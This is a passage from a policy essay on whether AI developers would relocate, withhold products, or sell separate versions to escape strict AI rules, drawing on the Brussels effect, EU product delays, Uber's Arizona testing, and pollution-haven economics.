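Developers would also have a strong reason to contest the boundaries. A company could add a confirmation button that users click without reading, then claim that its agent was no longer autonomous. Testing that claim would mean examining how people use the system, which requires a regulator as well as a court. The hospital tool looks exempt because it has one job and a doctor approves each dose, but the same model may also run autonomous agents for other customers. A developer could respond by selling hospitals a narrow model and accepting liability for the general one, which would produce a two-tier market.

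The exemption for guaranteed control is the part most directly tied to architecture, but no frontier developer could claim it today. *How to not build AGI* aims to prevent such systems from being built, so Aguirre would accept that result. The exemption is less useful to a developer that wants to redesign its model and stay in business. Guide Labs, for example, can't guarantee what a much more capable agent built like Steerling would do. Unless a regulator gave partial credit for readability, a developer could pay the full cost of an inspectable design and still face strict liability.

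## Whether developers would move to places with weaker rules

Aguirre would make the developers of the most dangerous systems pay for all the harm they cause, and Russell would make developers prove safety before release. A developer that disliked such a rule might try to avoid it. It could move its headquarters and staff, or only train its models in another country. It could also stop selling in the place with the rule, or sell a special version there and change nothing elsewhere.

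### What the rule applies to

Which of these responses works depends on what brings a developer under the rule.

| The rule applies to | Move the company | Move the training | Withhold the product | Sell a different version there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a model in the territory | No help | No help | Escapes the rule | Confines the change to one market |
| Training a model in the territory | Helps only if the training moves too | Escapes the rule | No help | No help |
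| Companies based in the territory | Escapes the rule | No help | No help | No help |

Suppose France prohibited training large end-to-end models on French soil. A developer could train one in Norway and still sell it in France. If France prohibited the sale instead, the developer would have to comply or give up its French customers, wherever its data centre and offices were.

Developers can easily avoid rules on training by moving it, because they already train models in data centres far from their offices and can use any site with enough chips and electricity. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected that research would probably leave the EU if its AI law covered research and development as well as products. The EU AI Act mostly avoids this problem by applying to anyone who puts a system on the European market. Russell's certification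 before release would also regulate sale. Aguirre's cap on computing power applies to training, so a country that adopted it alone would mainly send training abroad, unless it also barred models trained above the cap elsewhere.

### Bradford's five conditions

A rule on sale can also change products outside the territory. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how this happens with European rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Europe does not need to force its standards on anyone abroad, because companies that have to meet them in Europe often find it simpler to meet them everywhere. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gave five conditions, all of which must hold:

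- The territory has a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- It has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Capital can go elsewhere, but consumers stay where they are.
- Companies can't profitably divide their production, so they make one product for all markets.

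Bradford says the last condition, that production is indivisible, matters most. The reason can be legal, as when two global companies can't merge in some countries and not in others. It can be technical, when engineers can't separate a service by market, or economic, when running two product lines would lose too much of the saving from scale. Some companies could divide their production but prefer not to, because they don't want customers elsewhere to think they get worse treatment than Europeans.

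Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the EU AI Act while it was still a draft. They thought the conditions held fairly well for AI in general and predicted that companies would offer some EU-compliant products worldwide. For high-risk uses, which the Commission estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market, their prediction varied by sector. They expected it to hold for medical devices, which cost a lot to develop and sell internationally, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Banks' rules come closest to requiring a readable model, but on their analysis those rules are among the least likely to spread abroad.

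### Whether a company can divide a model's design

Siegmann and Anderljung made the fifth condition practical to test by asking how early in development the compliant version has to separate from the other version, a split they call the fork. A late fork is cheap. To comply with a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Adding a label that tells users they are talking to a chatbot is also a late fork, and extra training of a finished model often is too. But if a rule affects the original training, the developer has to pay for that training twice or sell the compliant model to everyone.

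Developers choose an architecture before training starts, so a requirement for an inspectable one would force the earliest fork. This seems to favour a worldwide change, but the theory also requires that the compliant product not be much worse. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 25 of it in the EU, and the EU requires an inspectable design that no assurance layer can replace. The table shows what the developer would earn after paying for any second model. The performance penalty and the cost of the second model are invented figures.

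| Response | Penalty 5%, second model costs 10 | Penalty 20%, second model costs 10 | Penalty 30%, second model costs 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectable design everywhere | **95** | 80 | 70 |
| Inspectable design in the EU only | 88.75 | **85** | 70.5 |
| Leave the EU | 75 | 75 | **75** |

The developer changes its design everywhere only if the penalty on its sales outside Europe is less than the cost of a second model, and the penalty on all its sales is less than the 25 it would lose by leaving. An early fork makes the second model more expensive, so the first condition is easier to meet. But a change of architecture also tends to bring a large penalty, which makes both conditions harder to meet. The developer could also make the second model cheaper by training a smaller network to imitate its main one. If that cost 2, even a 5% penalty would lead it to sell the inspectable design only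 in Europe.

The EU still has far more leverage than a niche. No developer would accept a penalty above 25% here, compared with about 11% when the regulated customers were banks and hospitals worth 10. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a few large companies can coordinate, as Google and Facebook did when they applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide, and joint adoption would shrink the penalty.

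### What has happened since 2022

The third condition, the will to regulate strictly, has weakened since Siegmann and Anderljung published their paper. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later and withdrew the liability proposal meant to accompany them. The paper's forecast for those duties therefore remains untested.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, and the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code covers documentation, copyright and the management of serious risks. When a developer assesses the risks of its main model for the EU, the assessment covers the same model it sells everywhere, so this is probably a Brussels effect. But the code leaves the choice of architecture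 to the developer.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected that companies might launch products elsewhere first and bring them to Europe later. Several did so because of privacy and competition rules, and the AI Act was not the main cause of any of these delays.

| Product | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March 2023 after an order from Italy's privacy regulator | Returned on 28 April with new privacy notices, a way to object to training and an age check |
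| Google's Bard | Google left the EU out when it expanded to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 | Arrived on 13 July with more privacy controls |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold the features back, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms | Reached iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025, about five months after the US launch |
| Meta AI | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts | Arrived in March 2025 as a text chatbot with fewer features |
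| Meta's Llama models that read images | Meta withheld them from EU developers in 2024 | The licence for the next generation, in April 2025, kept the exclusion |

In four of the five cases the company came back within a year, which fits Bradford's view that the market is too large to leave. Llama shows that a company will stay away longer when little revenue is at stake, since Meta gave these models away free. Even then, the licence let Europeans use products that others had built on the models.

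As far as outsiders can tell, none of the returning companies changed its model's architecture. They added notices and settings or removed features, all of which are late forks. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that Italy's order contributed, though OpenAI was under similar pressure from business customers.

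### Uber's year in Arizona

The best-known relocation in AI involved testing, which a company can move much more easily than its customers. In December 2016 Uber began to test self-driving cars in San Francisco without the required state permit, which 20 other companies had obtained. Uber argued that its cars didn't need one because they could not drive themselves continuously. California revoked the registrations of all 16 cars on 21 December, and the next day Uber shipped them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had been advertising his state on Twitter as an alternative to California's "over-regulation" (Galvan 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016) quotes California's motor vehicle department as saying that it could issue the permit in under 72 hours.

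Uber later moved about 200 vehicles and hundreds of employees to Arizona, according to Automotive Fleet. But it also complied with California's rules and was testing in San Francisco again by March 2018 (Fortune, 2018). So Uber used Arizona while it found California's stricter rules inconvenient, then worked in both states.

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, says the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety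 culture and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" among the contributing factors.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber let its California permit lapse, and *Uber gives up autonomous vehicle testing rights in Calif* (2018) reports that the company would have had to address the investigations to get a new one. *Uber ends self-driving program in Arizona after fatal crash* (Liedtke, 2018) reports that Uber closed the Arizona programme in May, cutting about 300 jobs, and planned to resume testing in Pittsburgh. The board also recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a safety plan before testing self-driving vehicles.

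This case supports both sides of the argument. Uber left within a day over a permit that cost it very little, so a rule with a real performance penalty might drive out many more companies. But 20 of Uber's competitors took the permit and stayed, and the state that had welcomed Uber shut the programme down after one death.

### Threats to leave

Companies threaten to leave a jurisdiction more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and ChatGPT has remained available there. The Act was still a draft, so his first statement may have been a negotiating tactic.

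In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving headquarters wouldn't help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the warning was never tested.

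A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. No leading developer appears to have left the state because of it. This is weak evidence about how they would respond to a strict mandate, because they were already publishing much of what the law required. Even if no developer leaves, the threat of leaving can lead legislators who believe it to weaken a bill, which lets developers stay without changing their designs.

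### An order that Anthropic could not confine

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to disable both models for everyone.

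Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to be able to tell customers apart cheaply, since an internet address usually shows which country someone is in. But an address doesn't show citizenship. An order limited to users abroad would probably have left the models on sale in the United States. This one also affected Americans because Anthropic had no quick way to identify them, which made the service what Bradford calls technically indivisible.

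The Trump administration lifted the order on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Those concerns were about cybersecurity, according to ABC News (2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

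Moving would not have helped Anthropic, at least not in time, because its staff, offices and most important customers were in the country that gave the order. A home government can thus stop a frontier model within hours. Washington did so even though Siegmann and Anderljung had thought the US unlikely to be stricter than the EU. But the order restricted who could use the models, not how Anthropic built them. Anthropic couldn't apply the rule to only one group, so it withdrew the product, and there is no public sign that it redesigned anything.

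### What economists have measured about factories

Environmental economists have studied relocation for decades with much better data. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting industries towards countries with weaker ones. The rival Porter hypothesis predicts that strict rules lead companies to invent cleaner methods, which may save more than the rules cost. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the evidence on both.

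Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that strict environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity and affect where companies put their plants, mostly in the short run and in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But they judged these effects small next to general trends in production. The rules also led to new clean technology, though its benefits didn't seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

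More recent studies disagree about the size of the effect. Several found that strict rules clearly reduced exports of polluting goods. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, rechecked this with a better model of trade among 31 countries from 1990 to 2006 and found the effect only in a small group of manufacturing sectors. Colmer, Martin and colleagues, in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, studied the EU's carbon market, which makes companies hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Regulated manufacturers cut their emissions by 14–16% without shrinking, and there was no sign that they had outsourced polluting production. However, the EU gave many manufacturers free permits, partly to stop them leaving, so the result doesn't show what they would have done if they had had to buy all their permits.

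The evidence on pollution havens should be applied to AI with caution, mainly because of the cost of the rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that US paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1% of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005. An inspectable design that needs 8 times the computing power is a far larger burden, and no study of pollution havens shows how companies respond to one that size. A developer can also copy a finished model to another continent in hours, while steelworks are hard to move.

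However, most environmental rules apply to the factory, so a company that moves its factory can still sell its steel in the old market. A rule on the sale of AI models would still apply to a developer's sales in that market after it moved. Frontier developers are also hard to move because their researchers live near one another, their data centres take years to build, and the US government controls exports of the best chips. The pollution evidence therefore suggests that few developers would move their companies over a modest rule. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would withhold a product or sell two versions, which are cheaper responses.

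### Customers who switch to Chinese models

Even if no American developer moved, customers could switch to foreign suppliers that the rule didn't bind. Many already use Chinese open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, adapt and run. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it has deployed, though neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

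In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began an investigation that included the two companies (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). In their joint report of 20 November, the committees attribute the adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen, both Republicans, compare it with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

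This is good evidence that customers would switch quickly. They adopted these models without any rule pushing them to, so a rule that made American models 20% worse or more expensive would give them another reason. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce at the point of sale, because customers can download these models for free. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly conclude, in general terms, that customers outside a regulated market will be sensitive to any loss of quality because they can choose unregulated products.

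A rule on use would still apply. A European bank that scored loans with Qwen would have the same duties as one that used Claude, but would have to meet them without the supplier's cooperation. The chairmen's 12 recommendations also include rules on use, such as barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that records which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Replacing a model takes time, though. DoorDash estimated that replacing one it had built into a larger system would take six months.

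Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its design inspectable, since nobody can read its goals from billions of numbers. The chairmen worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which is close to Russell's worry about all end-to-end models. They mainly propose finding out where a model came from and building an American alternative. An American model that competes with Qwen on price and performance would have even less room to give up performance for inspectability, so this kind of concern about China could make a mandate for inspectable designs less likely.

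### Why aircraft makers can't shop for a regulator

In aviation, governments have reduced this problem through agreements. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the rules behind them meet international minimum standards. An aircraft maker's home authority certifies the design, and foreign authorities then validate that approval without repeating all the tests. The EU and the United States have had a detailed agreement of this kind since 2011.

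Recognition saves the maker money, but it also makes it harder to avoid strict rules by moving. A maker that moved to a country with a lax authority would get a certificate that the big markets might not accept, and airlines would not buy an aircraft that they couldn't fly to Paris or New York. Foreign authorities also keep the right to do their own reviews. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US authority cleared the aircraft to fly again on 18 November 2020. EASA no longer relied on the American review alone, so it did its own and cleared the aircraft ten weeks later with some conditions of its own.

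Frontier AI has no equivalent of aviation's design certificate or of the agreed minimum standard behind it. The nearest attempt was ARIA's plan for a consensus on gatekeepers, which Dalrymple no longer thinks the main powers would join. Aviation had advantages that AI lacks, since every country wanted foreign aircraft to land safely and aircraft, unlike models, can't be downloaded. If EASA's rules for machine learning become final, they will probably spread through existing aviation agreements to companies that build AI for aircraft. They would affect the developer of a general-purpose model used in such a product only through its customer, because no aviation authority certifies the model by itself.
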